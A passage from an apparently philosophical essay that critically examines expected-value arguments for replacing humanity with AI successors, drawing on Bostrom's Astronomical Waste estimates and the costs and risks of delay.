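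The example favors successionists in several ways. It puts humans and successors on a single scale, leaves out the rights of living people, and gives humanity no extra value for being the particular thing it is. It also assumes that failed successors would be worth nothing, though they might suffer horribly. If their future were worth −10, replacing now at *p* = 0.5 would have an expected value of 0, and waiting would be better unless it lost all the value at stake. The example also omits the option of building some successors and living alongside them.

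In another way, it overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that we would learn the truth. Suppose our best test for good successors gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. At *p* = 0.5, if the test indicated that they were worthless, there would still be a 20 per cent chance that they were worth 10. Replacing ourselves would then have an expected value of 2, which is more than 1, so someone who cared only about expected value would replace us whatever the result. The test would have to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to change that decision. If McClelland is right about consciousness, we may not have such a test for a very long time.

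But a successionist who went ahead with the replacement anyway would be risking all of humanity on a machine that had failed the test. Many people would take that as a reason not to use expected value to decide whether to replace humanity.

### The cost of delay

Waiting might seem to sacrifice a great deal, because a civilisation that spread to other stars could support an enormous number of lives. Bostrom (2003) estimates in *Astronomical Waste* that our local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and could support about 10²³ biological humans. By this estimate, delaying its settlement loses more than ten trillion potential lives per second, or about 10²⁹ per second if simulated people are included.

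Bostrom nevertheless concludes that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while a catastrophe could lose all of it. He calculates that reducing the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

At that rate, waiting a century would lose at most about one ten-millionth of the future's value, far less than the 9 per cent or 1 per cent in the invented example. Even if good successors were worth a million times as much as the human future, instead of ten times, waiting would still be better at *p* = 0.5.

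Bostrom's argument doesn't specifically protect humans, though. The catastrophes he has in mind would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently limit what it could achieve, and replacing humans with a flourishing civilisation of machines might do neither. His argument gives a utilitarian a strong reason to avoid worthless successors, but no reason to keep humans once good successors are available.

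The risks we would face while waiting could matter much more than the lost time. If war or disease had a 2 per cent chance of permanently ending civilisation during the century we waited, *c* would be about 2 per cent. That would favour replacing ourselves now at *p* = 0.9, but not at *p* = 0.5. A successionist who relied on this would have to be more than about 83 per cent sure that the successors were good, and assume that they were safe from similar disasters.

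Speed matters more to people who care mainly about those who already exist. Bostrom notes that people alive today can benefit from advanced technology only if it arrives before they die, and Barnett objects to long delays in AI partly because ageing will kill billions of people during them. This may be a good reason to speed up work on AI that can cure diseases, but the people it is meant to help would gain nothing from being replaced.
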